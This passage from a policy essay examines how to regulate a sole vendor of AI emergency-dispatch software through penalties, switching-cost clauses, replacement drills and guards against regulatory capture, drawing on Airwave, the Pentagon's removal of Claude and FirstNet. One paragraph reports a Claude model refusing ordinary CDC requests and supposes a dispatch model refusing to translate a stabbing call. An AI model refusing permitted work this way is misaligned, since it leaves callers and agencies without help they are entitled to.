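Experience with electricity suggests that specific penalties work better. According to Brown and Sappington, Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) found that in American electricity distribution between 1993 and 1999, power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation, except where the rules included explicit financial penalties for poor service. *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, a student paper by Malla, covers 62 American companies from 1998 to 2011. It found that standards backed by penalties or rewards shortened power cuts by a little under 4% but had no clear effect on how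 often they happened.

In theory, the penalty should equal the harm to the public. The vendor then prevents a failure whenever doing so costs less than the harm, even if the authority doesn't know what prevention costs. The vendor that could save $1m a year by cutting back its tests would keep testing, because the 20 extra wrong addresses would bring $4m in penalties at $200,000 each, the higher of the two earlier estimates.

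In practice, penalties are usually capped. Massachusetts caps them at 2.5% of an electricity company's transmission and distribution revenue. This is enough to hurt a utility. In one evaluation, Massachusetts Electric had to pay $13.7m when its net income was about $80m. But 2.5% of a dispatch vendor's $10m revenue is $250,000, which would not deter it from cutting $1m from testing. The cap should be higher for a small vendor whose errors can kill people.

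Even if penalties are unlimited, a company can't pay more than it has. The Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing billions of dollars in possible wildfire liabilities. Brown and Sappington observe that regulators therefore often order specific protections, such as buried cables, against rare disasters and pay for them. An emergency service could likewise order and pay for a second data centre and regular drills in working manually.

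### Measures for AI dispatch, and how to game them

The most important measure is missed emergencies, meaning urgent calls that the software ranks as less urgent. A vendor can reduce these to zero by marking every call urgent. Suppose 200,000 of the region's 2 million calls are urgent and the software misses 1% of them, or 2,000. Marking everything urgent would eliminate those misses but create 1.8 million false alarms. The authority should therefore penalize both misses and false alarms, and identify the true emergencies from ambulance and hospital records so that the vendor can't decide what counts as one.

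Delay is easy to measure, but an average can hide long waits. If the transcript takes two seconds to appear on 99% of calls and a minute on the rest, the average is 2.6 seconds, yet 20,000 callers a year wait a minute. A standard for the slowest 1% of calls would reveal these waits. The vendor might respond by displaying a poor transcript quickly and correcting it later, so the standard should measure the time from the caller's words until the correct address first appears.

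An overall error rate can hide bad service for people who speak less common languages. Suppose that 5% of calls are in other languages and that the software gets the address wrong on 1% of them, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The vendor could cut its overall error rate by about a third by halving errors in the main language alone. If the authority sets a standard for each language, the vendor may transfer difficult callers to a human interpreter and leave their calls out of the results, so the standard should count transferred calls. At a 1% error rate, a language with 500 calls a year would produce only about five errors, too few to judge the service, so the authority also needs to test the software on extra recorded calls.

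Time on manual fallback measures how long the staff have to work without the AI. Malla found that most electricity companies count only power cuts of at least five minutes, and that most leave out major storms. Under a similar rule, a dispatch vendor with 60 outages of four minutes each in a year would report none of its four hours of downtime. Leaving out storms would be worse, because many people call during them. The authority can keep its own record by sending a test call through the system every minute.

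A penalty for fallback time also encourages a vendor to keep a faulty system running. If a bad update causes wrong addresses on 10% of calls, normal traffic produces 23 wrong addresses an hour. At $50,000 each, the figure used earlier for a typical wrong address, the harm is more than $1m an hour. The penalty for switching to manual working should be far smaller than that, and the authority's own staff should also be able to switch the system off.

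### The Bell System as a regulated monopoly

The American telephone system is an example of a regulated monopoly that lasted for most of a century. In the early 1900s AT&T, which owned the Bell System, was buying independent telephone companies and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines. In December 1913, under pressure from the government, it agreed to connect them, to sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, and to stop buying competitors without official approval. Congress relaxed the limit on mergers in 1921, and AT&T remained dominant.

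Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, promised "universal service", meaning a single system that connected everyone with a telephone. The phrase later came to mean an affordable telephone in every home. Regulators held down the price of local service for households, partly by charging more for long-distance calls. The share of American households with a telephone rose from about a third in 1920 to about nine in ten by 1970. Rising incomes explain part of this increase, but it is still a strong record.

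Bell also banned its customers from attaching other companies' equipment, saying it might damage the network. The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. Its maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1948. The FCC sided with AT&T, but a court overturned that decision in 1956. The general ban lasted until 1968, when the FCC ruled in favour of the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone network. AT&T then required a protective device between its lines and other companies' equipment, until the FCC replaced that requirement in the 1970s with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet.

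Bell's concern about damage had some basis, and the ground stop of November 2026 shows how much harm one incompatible or badly configured device can do. A dispatch vendor will have similar reasons for refusing to connect a rival's translation tool. The authority can address them by publishing a technical test and allowing any product that passes to connect.

The government settled another antitrust suit in 1956 by making Bell license all its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that this increased later innovation based on those patents by 17%, mainly at young and small companies. The 2020 version reports that the increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that a new telephone company could use Bell's inventions but still needed Bell's permission to connect to its network.

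By 1974 Bell had more than 85% of local service, a similar share of long-distance service and 82% of the equipment market. The government sued Bell again that year, accusing it of using its local networks to shut out rivals. Under a 1982 agreement, AT&T gave up its local companies on January 1, 1984. Those companies had to offer every long-distance company equal access and could buy equipment from anyone. The share of their equipment that they bought from Bell's manufacturer fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

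*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it hadn't. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but the number of its important patents did not fall. The new patents also covered a wider range of technologies.

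Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but research spending in the industry rose too, which makes it less likely that companies were just patenting more of what they invented. The study doesn't measure reliability, which matters more in emergency dispatch. Still, the gain came from companies outside Bell, even though Bell had one of the best industrial laboratories in the world. An authority should therefore be sceptical of a sole vendor that asks for wider exclusive rights to pay for its research.

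Price regulation may have given Bell a reason to exclude its rivals. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that strict control of local prices could have pushed Bell to seek profits in less regulated markets, although they consider this debatable. A dispatch vendor with a capped price might earn more by making rival body cameras work badly with its call software, so that police departments buy the vendor's cameras instead. The franchise should require the vendor to connect other companies' cameras and records systems on the same terms as its own, and the connection tests should be in place before the service starts.

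## Keeping the ability to replace the vendor

A price cap or an index protects the authority only while the contract lasts. After that, the vendor's price depends mostly on what it would cost the authority to leave, which economists call the switching cost.

Suppose leaving its vendor would cost the illustrative region $40m: $18m for a new vendor's set-up, $12m to run the old and new systems side by side for a year, $6m to move and check ten years of records, and $4m for lawyers and project staff. If a rival would then handle the calls for $4m a year, switching to it for five years would cost $60m in total, the same as staying with the incumbent at $12m a year. The incumbent can therefore charge up to $8m a year more than its rival before the region would save money by switching, ignoring interest. In general, this margin is S / T, where S is the switching cost and T is the length of the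 new contract in years.

A ten-year contract would halve the margin to $4m a year by giving the region longer to recover the cost of moving, but it would also tie the region to the new vendor for longer. A rival may offer to pay part of the $40m itself, hoping to earn the money back when it is the incumbent next time.

The $8m limit holds only if a rival can take over in time. If the contract ends in six months and a replacement takes eighteen, the region's only alternative to the incumbent is a year without the AI. At the lower of the two rates assumed earlier, one preventable death in 50,000 calls, 40 people would die preventable deaths that year, so the region would accept almost any price. This is the worst form of hold-up, the problem of one side using the other's commitment to a relationship to get better terms.

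### A radio network that Britain couldn't leave

Every police, fire and ambulance service in England, Scotland and Wales communicates over Airwave, a dedicated radio network with more than 300,000 users. The Court of Appeal's *Airwave Solutions Limited & Ors v Competition and Markets Authority & Anor* (2025) gives the network's history. In 2000 the government sought a company to build, own and run the network for up to 19 years. Three groups of companies formed to compete for the contract, but only BT submitted a bid. The charges were supposed to repay the cost of the network by the end of the contract, which had no provision for an extension.

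The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, planned to replace Airwave by 2020 with the Emergency Services Network (ESN), which runs mainly over a commercial mobile network and carries more data. In December 2015 it gave the main ESN contract to the mobile operator EE and another, for user services, to Motorola. That same month Motorola agreed to buy Airwave from the investment group Macquarie, so it was helping to build a network that would end its income from Airwave.

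The Home Office could have ended the Airwave contract because Motorola was buying the company. Instead, in February 2016, it agreed that Motorola would keep running Airwave at a fixed price until the Home Office gave notice. The fixed price probably looked harmless because Airwave was due to close in about four years. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition law, cleared the purchase after hearing the Home Office's views.

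But ESN fell far behind schedule. By 2021 the Home Office did not expect it to be ready before the end of 2026, and in 2023 the CMA thought 2029 more likely. Motorola agreed to some discounts between 2016 and 2018, but talks in 2021 did not lead to a new price for the years after 2022. In December 2021 the Home Office used its right to keep Airwave running until the end of 2026, at the prices agreed in 2016. Motorola's ESN contract ended in 2022.

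The Home Office complained to the CMA in April 2021. Two years later, the CMA published its finding that the emergency services were "locked in" to a monopoly. Customers had paid for the network by the end of 2019, so it cost much less to run after that, but the price barely changed. The CMA estimated that Motorola would make £1.27 billion more from 2020 to 2029 than it could in a competitive market, equivalent to overcharging by almost £200m a year. Airwave brought in about 7% of Motorola's worldwide revenue and 21% of its pre-tax profit.

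The estimate depends on what the old network was worth in 2020. Motorola wanted to value it at the cost of a replacement. The CMA allowed only £80m, to cover newer investments and the equipment's value in other uses. It reasoned that customers would otherwise pay twice for the same transmitters. This seems right for a contract that was meant to repay the whole investment by 2019, but it would be unfair to a vendor whose contract had promised payment over a longer period.

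Motorola replied that companies had already competed for this market twice, in 2000 and 2015, and that the Home Office had freely agreed the later terms. It said its returns over the whole life of the contract were below what the Home Office had accepted in 2000. It also argued that the Home Office could have bought the network at any time, and that the real failure was the delay to ESN. The last point has some force, since the Home Office managed the ESN project and passed up its chance to end the contract in 2016. But that only explains how Motorola got its bargaining power and doesn't make the resulting price competitive.

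In August 2023 the CMA imposed a price cap that lasts until the end of 2029. The cap lets Motorola recover its costs and earn a reasonable return, and according to the CMA it cut the bill by almost £200m a year. Motorola challenged the findings before the Competition Appeal Tribunal and lost in December 2023.

At the Court of Appeal, Motorola argued that the prospect of ESN already restrained its prices. The judges answered that a replacement with no reliable arrival date gives customers little bargaining power, and that the only real customer, the Home Office, had already decided to move everyone to ESN when it could. Motorola also called the zero valuation irrational, because the contract let the Home Office take over the network's assets at "fair market value". The court found that uncertainty about this clause was part of the problem. It rejected Motorola's case on January 30, 2025, and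 Motorola could not appeal further.

On November 24, 2026, the CMA opened a review of the cap. It is considering whether the order is still appropriate and effective, whether to vary or revoke it, and what changes it would need (Wraight, 2026, *CMA reviews Airwave charge control and asks if it should be varied*). Responses are due by January 8, 2027. The order required a review by the end of 2026, so the launch is little evidence of the likely outcome.

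The cap took effect 43 months after the overcharging began. By then the emergency services had overpaid by roughly £700m, at almost £200m a year. They were fortunate to have a regulator with the power to change a contract's price, since few regional governments do.

Three of Airwave's protections failed. The Home Office had the right to buy the network, but nobody was sure which assets the clause covered or what they were worth, so its threat to buy was not credible. The contract provided for comparing Airwave's prices with those of similar services, but hardly any existed. Airwave and its replacement will also have to exchange calls for at least 27 months while users move across, and the link depends on Motorola's cooperation. The CMA found that Motorola could delay the link and had a financial reason to, and it did not need to show that Motorola had done so.

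The simplest remedy is to agree on the price of an extension before signing the franchise. In the illustrative region, a ten-year franchise pays the vendor $4m a year for handling calls and $1.8m a year to repay its set-up costs. If the replacement is late, the price should fall from $5.8m to $4m in year eleven, plus the cost of any new investment the extension needs. Without such a clause, the region would keep paying the extra $1.8m a year after it had repaid the set-up costs.

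### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Home Office wanted to leave its vendor but had no replacement. In 2026, the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Anthropic's Claude models, which were already used in classified systems.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The security clearance that allowed Anthropic to support classified projects took 18 months, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If clearance took as long for a replacement vendor that didn't already have it, that vendor could not have been ready for classified work in six months.

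The dispute was over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's terms barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use what it buys.

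On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed a formal designation on March 3.

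In a four-page memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the reasons. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in one operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

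Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. Once it has delivered a model to the Pentagon, it cannot alter the model, switch it off or see what users ask it. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies test before use. Anthropic also said the government was punishing it for publicly criticizing military uses of AI.

It sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

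| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law on sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | A broader 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, nothing suggested that it would sabotage its model | Yes, because it could limit what Claude does, whatever its motive |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
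| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

In California, the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court found the Pentagon's remaining claim, that it couldn't trust the company, hard to believe. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

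According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority answered the point about delivered models by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that any replacement vendor would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

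The D.C. Circuit's ruling left the designation in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the conflict with California also make a rehearing plausible.

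Both courts left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The California court said so explicitly, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. A local authority can't label a vendor a security risk, but it doesn't need to if its contract lets it leave without proving fault.

The government should also settle permitted uses before it awards a franchise. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. The court described this as an offer of flexibility, but an emergency service can't wait for a vendor's permission. The contract should list every forbidden use and bar the vendor from adding more during the term.

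Restrictions can also come from the model itself. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A dispatch model might likewise refuse to translate a caller's description of a stabbing. The authority's tests should include such calls.

### Did the Pentagon finish?

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. One court dates the order to March 5 and the other to March 6, so the deadline was September 1 or 2.

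The Pentagon missed the deadline. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was done and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the work on Maven, a military data platform run by the software company Palantir, had moved "months ago". On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean article relaying the BBC's report, 정 (2026) writes that this was about two months late, although the dates imply little more than one. However, Toh and Mullins wrote the same month that the Pentagon was still struggling to get Claude out of critical systems.

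Michael wrote the memo that justified the removal, so he had reason to describe it as a success. The reports may also cover different systems, because Claude was built into contractors' products as well as the Pentagon's own. An authority that replaces a vendor should define in advance when the replacement is complete. A sensible definition is that no live call depends on the old software, including copies inside other companies' products.

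Accounts of the replacements differ too. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. That official blamed the Pentagon's platform, which did not allow users to build AI agents or connect the AI to their email. Even a good replacement model can therefore disappoint users if the platform does not connect it to their other tools.

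Michael, who did not want to defend Anthropic, said it had been a mistake to rely on only one model because any developer can fall behind. Civilian agencies were no better prepared. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude, and on March 2, three days after the president's order, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An authority should identify its dependencies and possible alternatives before it has to replace a vendor.

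### An interruption the vendor didn't choose

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

If the region's dispatch software had depended on one of those models, the region would have had to handle about 104,000 calls without that model during those 19 days. The vendor would have done nothing wrong, and contracts usually excuse a company that obeys a government order, so the region would have collected no penalties.

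A second developer's model would have helped, unless the government restricted that one too. According to Lawfare's analysis, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Two American developers' models can therefore fail for the same reason even if they share no code or servers. A weaker, older model that the authority has downloaded and tested is a better backup, because restrictions on the most advanced models are less likely to apply to it.

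### What procurement rules require

American and British rules address lock-in but leave most of the work to the buyer. In Memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office tells federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, and points them to contract terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge to a successor, and transparent pricing. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, so it would not have applied to Claude on classified networks. It also doesn't bind cities or states, which run most of the country's emergency centres.

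Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, treats an extension of more than 10% of a contract's maximum term as a substantial change, which normally requires a new competition. For a 19-year contract like Airwave's, the limit would be just under two years, while the CMA expects Airwave to run about ten years past its original end date. But the act has exceptions, and a minister would surely find one that applied if the only other options were an unlawful extension or police losing radio service.

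Another of the act's exceptions lets a public body buy more from its existing supplier without a competition if another supplier's product would be incompatible and cause disproportionate technical difficulties. American rules have long allowed something similar when changing suppliers would duplicate costs that competition is unlikely to recover. Both exceptions are reasonable in a single case, but over time they give a vendor whose product is hard to connect to others a legal argument for keeping the work. The authority can weaken that argument only through the terms of the first contract.

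### Clauses that make leaving cheaper

The authority should own the call recordings, the transcripts, the corrections that call takers make, the software's settings and prompts, and the logs of its errors and outages. A legal right to them is of little use if the vendor holds the only copy, so the vendor should deliver everything monthly, in a documented format, to storage the authority controls. Even with complete data, a new vendor won't know why the old one set up the software as it did. Some AI developers forbid customers from using a model's output to train a competing model, so the authority should check whether that restricts what a new vendor may do with the transcripts.

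Open interfaces let another vendor's product connect to the dispatch system, the maps and the phone lines. The authority should own the specifications and test them by connecting a rival's product while the incumbent still wants the contract renewed. Airwave shows the risk of not doing so, because the Home Office needed Motorola's help with the link when giving that help would cost Motorola money. But an interface standard can't make two models behave alike. For example, a new model's summary may fit the same box on the screen but leave out a caller's allergy.

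The authority should keep its own test set in use after the award, because running the difficult calls through a new product shows within days whether the product is good enough. The Pentagon tested each version of Claude independently and could test a replacement in the same way. A test set becomes less useful as the calls change, so the authority should replace perhaps a fifth of it every year. The test set does not measure whether a vendor can train staff at 20 centres or answer the phone at night.

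Under an escrow agreement, an independent company stores a copy of the software and releases it to the authority if the vendor goes bankrupt or withdraws the service. Escrow can include the AI model, and the evidence about Claude Gov suggests this would work, since a delivered model keeps running without its developer. But a stored model gets no improvements, and after a year or two it may be well behind. The authority also needs machines and engineers to run it, which would cost about $3m a year on the earlier estimate. The hardest part is getting a copy, because the leading developers guard their best models closely and a dispatch vendor that rents one can't hand it over. Escrow is therefore realistic for the application and for downloadable models. The authority should pay someone to rebuild the service from the stored files every year to check that none are missing.

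When a developer retires a model, the authority needs enough warning to replace it. If testing takes one month, correcting the prompts takes two and certification takes three, six months' notice leaves no time for a failed test, so nine is safer. The developer should also give notice of updates that change a model's behaviour but not its name. The authority's contract binds only the dispatch vendor, so the vendor needs the same promise from its developer and should show the authority proof of it. Even with both promises, the authority would have had no warning of the government's order on June 12.

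Step-in rights allow the authority to take temporary control of the service, using the vendor's staff and systems, if the vendor fails badly. They suit a vendor that is close to bankruptcy but still has a working product. They are much less useful if the engineers have already left, or if the fault is in a developer's model that neither the vendor nor the authority controls. Oakland had similar powers over its cable company but no staff who could have used them. The authority should name the people who would take over, give them access to the systems in advance, and pay the vendor to train them.

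The contract should list the equipment that the exit payment buys at each break point, because "fair market value" is too vague for a system with one user. It should also set a daily rate for the vendor's help during the handover, because a vendor that has just lost the business has little reason to be generous. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon leave, but not every company would do the same.

### A yearly replacement drill

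The authority can't rely on any of these clauses until it has used them. Once a year it should load the latest export of its data into a rival product, connect the product to one centre through the open interfaces and run the test set. Call takers should then try the product on recorded calls and, if that goes well, use it for a few quiet shifts with the incumbent's system running alongside. This drill measures how many weeks the region would need to change vendors permanently, whereas an outage drill checks whether a backup takes over within minutes.

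In the illustrative region, connecting and training one centre costs $200,000 and the test set costs $400,000, so a drill costs about $600,000 a year. The table assumes that drills and the contract clauses together halve the cost of leaving the vendor.

| Part of the switching cost | Unprepared | Prepared | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vendor's set-up | $18m | $12m | The authority owns the corrected street data and the connections |
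| Running both systems side by side | $12m | $4m | Four months instead of twelve, because drills have already exposed many faults |
| Moving and checking records | $6m | $2m | The authority already holds monthly exports |
| Lawyers and project staff | $4m | $2m | The contract sets the terms for leaving |
| Total | $40m | $20m | |
| What the incumbent can add to a rival's price over five years | $8m a year | $4m a year | |

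Ten years of drills cost $6m, and the region could save up to $20m on the next five-year contract. It could get most of that saving without changing vendor, because an incumbent that has seen a rival's product work in one of its centres has reason to lower its bid.

If the same incumbent wins every renewal, other vendors will stop lending their engineers for drills, so the authority should pay those vendors for the engineers' time. It should also vary which rival's product it tests, because a rival that knows it is the only alternative can raise its price, and the incumbent can then raise its own by the same amount.

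Drill results go out of date quickly, since a product that passed two years ago probably runs on a different model now. The most important drill is the one before the renewal decision, and it should take place early enough for the authority to act on the results. If it shows that changing vendors would take eighteen months, the authority has to decide at least eighteen months before the contract ends, or it will be negotiating from the same position as the Home Office.

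## Keeping the overseer independent of the vendor

Price caps, penalties and replacement drills work only if officials are willing to use them against the vendor, and officials may become less willing after years of dealing with one company. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that oversight comes to serve the firm's interest instead of the public's. The risk is higher with a sole vendor, because there is no rival to complain about favours and officials can't manage for long without the firm they are supposed to discipline.

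### Why regulators side with the firm

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because the gains go to a few firms while the losses are spread across millions of people. Suppose the sole vendor in the illustrative region charges $16m a year for a service that costs it $10m. It gains $6m a year, so it can justify spending a few million on lobbyists and lawyers to protect that price. Each of the region's 4 million people loses $1.50 a year, which is too little to justify attending a council meeting.

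Stigler's argument seems to imply that a regulated firm gets everything it wants. Sam Peltzman explained in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) why it usually doesn't. In Peltzman's model, a politician sets the price p and wants support both from the firm, which likes profit, and from voters, who dislike high prices. The politician's best price satisfies

a × π′(p) = b

where π′(p) is the extra profit from raising the price by a dollar, a is the support the firm gives for each dollar of profit, and b is the support that voters withdraw. At the price an unregulated monopoly would choose, a small increase adds nothing to profit but still annoys voters, so the politician stays below it. At a price equal to cost, an increase is worth a lot to the firm, so the politician usually allows one. Capture therefore tends to be partial. If a monopoly would charge $20m for the $10m service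 and the authority gets the price down to $14m, the authority can look tough while the public still overpays by $4m a year.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1991) studies what happens when an auditor can hide information from the government. In the earlier example, the vendor's yearly cost is either $8m or $10m. Under a cap of $10m, an efficient vendor earns $2m a year unless an auditor finds proof that its cost is only $8m. The vendor would pay up to $2m a year to keep that proof hidden, and a promise of well-paid work later might be enough to persuade the auditor.

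The government can reward the auditor for finding proof, or it can reduce what the vendor gains from the auditor's silence. The choice of plans described earlier leaves an efficient vendor with $1m a year instead of $2m, which halves what it gains by winning over the auditor. Repaying actual costs would leave the vendor no reason to hide anything in this example, but also no reason to save money. An authority that doubts its own auditors may therefore do better with weaker incentives to save money.

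Officials can also depend on a firm for information without anyone doing them a favour. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand its flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A dispatch authority that gets its error counts from the vendor depends on the vendor in a similar way.

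Job prospects can also weaken an overseer's independence. Few people understand both emergency calls and language models, so the vendor will want to hire officials who do. An official who earns $120,000 and hopes for a $250,000 job at the vendor has a reason not to make enemies there. But the hope of a job can also make an official stricter, because companies like to hire people who have shown expertise. Officials who used to work for the vendor may also know where it hides problems.

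Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed the evidence in *Regulatory Capture* (2006) and found much more theory than data. In studies of the FCC, commissioners who came from the industry voted in its favor slightly more often, and some who later took industry jobs became friendlier to it in their last year as commissioners, but political party predicted votes better. Besley and Coate found that household electricity prices are lower in American states that elect their regulators than in states where politicians appoint them. This suggests that regulators pay attention to whoever can remove them, although low prices can also come from neglecting the network.

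People often allege capture simply because they dislike a decision. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They require anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required, and to show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended this and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. The last part is the hardest to prove, because a firm can benefit from an official's mistake without having caused it.

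### FirstNet, a franchise with one finalist

FirstNet, the American mobile network for emergency workers, is a good test of that standard. On September 11, 2001, police and firefighters struggled to reach each other because they had different radio systems and the phone lines were overloaded. In 2012 Congress created the First Responder Network Authority (the FirstNet Authority) to provide a single national network. The Congressional Research Service's *First Responder Network (FirstNet) Authority* (2026) reports that the law provided $7 billion from spectrum auctions and set aside 20 megahertz of radio spectrum. The law also placed the FirstNet Authority inside the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, but called it independent and gave it its own 15-member board.

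In March 2017 the FirstNet Authority awarded AT&T a 25-year contract to build and run the network, although the law allowed it to use several companies. The government had excluded at least two other bidders, pdvWireless and a group led by Rivada, from the final round. Rivada sued and lost about two weeks before the award. Verizon and T-Mobile did not bid. The Congressional Research Service, citing a news report from the day of the award, calls AT&T "the only competitive bidder". The FirstNet Authority therefore had some competition at first, but none when it settled the final terms.

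Money flows in both directions between the company and its overseer.

| Who pays | Who receives | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Government | AT&T | $6.5 billion for meeting construction and adoption targets, plus use of the spectrum |
| AT&T | FirstNet Authority | Yearly payments, about $18 billion over 25 years |
| FirstNet Authority | AT&T | New cell sites and upgrades, bought with those payments |
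| Police, fire and other agencies | AT&T | Subscriptions |

AT&T agreed to spend about $40 billion of its own money over the contract. In return, it can sell its ordinary customers any spectrum that emergency workers aren't using. The FirstNet Authority gets its money from AT&T, the company it oversees, and spends most of it on orders from AT&T.

AT&T's exclusive rights cover the contract and the spectrum, but no police or fire department has to subscribe. Verizon says its rival service, Frontline, has more than 40,000 public agencies as customers, while FirstNet reports about 31,000, though the two may count agencies differently. Some agencies use more than one network. The emergency centre in Chatham County, North Carolina, for example, uses FirstNet, Verizon and T-Mobile. Because agencies can choose other networks, AT&T has a reason to keep its service good that a sole dispatch vendor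 wouldn't have.

By January 2018 every state had chosen to join FirstNet instead of building its own network. The FirstNet Authority confirmed in December 2023 that AT&T had finished the first five-year build. The network is still expanding. Neenan (2026) reports in *FirstNet Authority Board Clears Orders for 220 New Cell Sites* that the board approved 220 more sites in September 2026, on top of 135 approved late in 2025. Telecompaper reports in *AT&T FirstNet switches on 5G SA core built for public safety* that AT&T has also launched a 5G core (the central equipment that routes traffic) for public safety alone.

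When AT&T's mobile network failed across the country on February 22, 2024, FirstNet already had its own core, separate from the one for AT&T's ordinary customers. The separate core did not prevent FirstNet from failing too, because the fault was in equipment that both networks shared. The FCC found that an employee had put misconfigured equipment into the live network without the peer review AT&T required. The network then disconnected every device, including FirstNet's, to protect itself. The outage lasted at least twelve hours and blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911. AT&T restored FirstNet first, after a little over two hours, but took about three hours to notify the agencies that used it.

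### What the auditors found

The Commerce Department's independent inspector general has repeatedly criticized how the FirstNet Authority supervises AT&T. The contract paid AT&T as it reached milestones, and originally required it to cover a set share of each state by each date. The inspector general's *FirstNet Authority Did Not Ensure the Nation's First Responders' Needs Were Continuing* (2024) describes how the FirstNet Authority replaced these state targets with a nationwide target. If the nationwide target is 95% of rural areas, AT&T can collect its payment even if a state with 5% of the country's rural area has no coverage.

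The FirstNet Authority said it was correcting a discrepancy, because AT&T's winning proposal had offered a nationwide test. But both the request for bids and the signed contract called for state-by-state coverage.

AT&T also missed a March 2021 deadline for its plan of new cell sites. The contract provided for damages of $238,233 a day, but after 161 days the FirstNet Authority extended the deadline by a year and gave up about $38.4m in damages. In exchange it received a report on network performance, but it never worked out whether the report was worth that much. For another contract change, its staff estimated that AT&T gained far more than the government did. When auditors asked for the figures behind the estimate, an official said they must exist but never produced them.

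AT&T also had targets for the number of devices that emergency workers connect to the network. According to the inspector general's *FirstNet Authority's Lack of Contract Oversight for Device Connection Targets* (2024), the FirstNet Authority once asked AT&T to stop reporting its progress because it thought the network was too new for AT&T to meet the targets. Later, AT&T warned two months before a deadline that it might miss the targets in several states. The FirstNet Authority lowered the targets to figures AT&T proposed. Its staff checked AT&T's data by reading thousands of lines for anything odd, and often deleted their working files afterwards.

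The FirstNet Authority replied that AT&T had delivered the network on schedule and at the agreed price, and that the changes reflected new technology. It counted more than 5.5 million connections, far above the original target for 2042. It also said that declaring AT&T in breach would have left emergency workers without a network. AT&T met the auditors in May 2024 to raise its own concerns.

The auditors answered that AT&T would have missed several milestones under the original terms, and that nobody had properly verified the connections. Both sides may be right. The auditors finished their fieldwork in June 2023 and did not assess the completed network, so their findings are better evidence that the government gave up bargaining power than that emergency workers got worse service.

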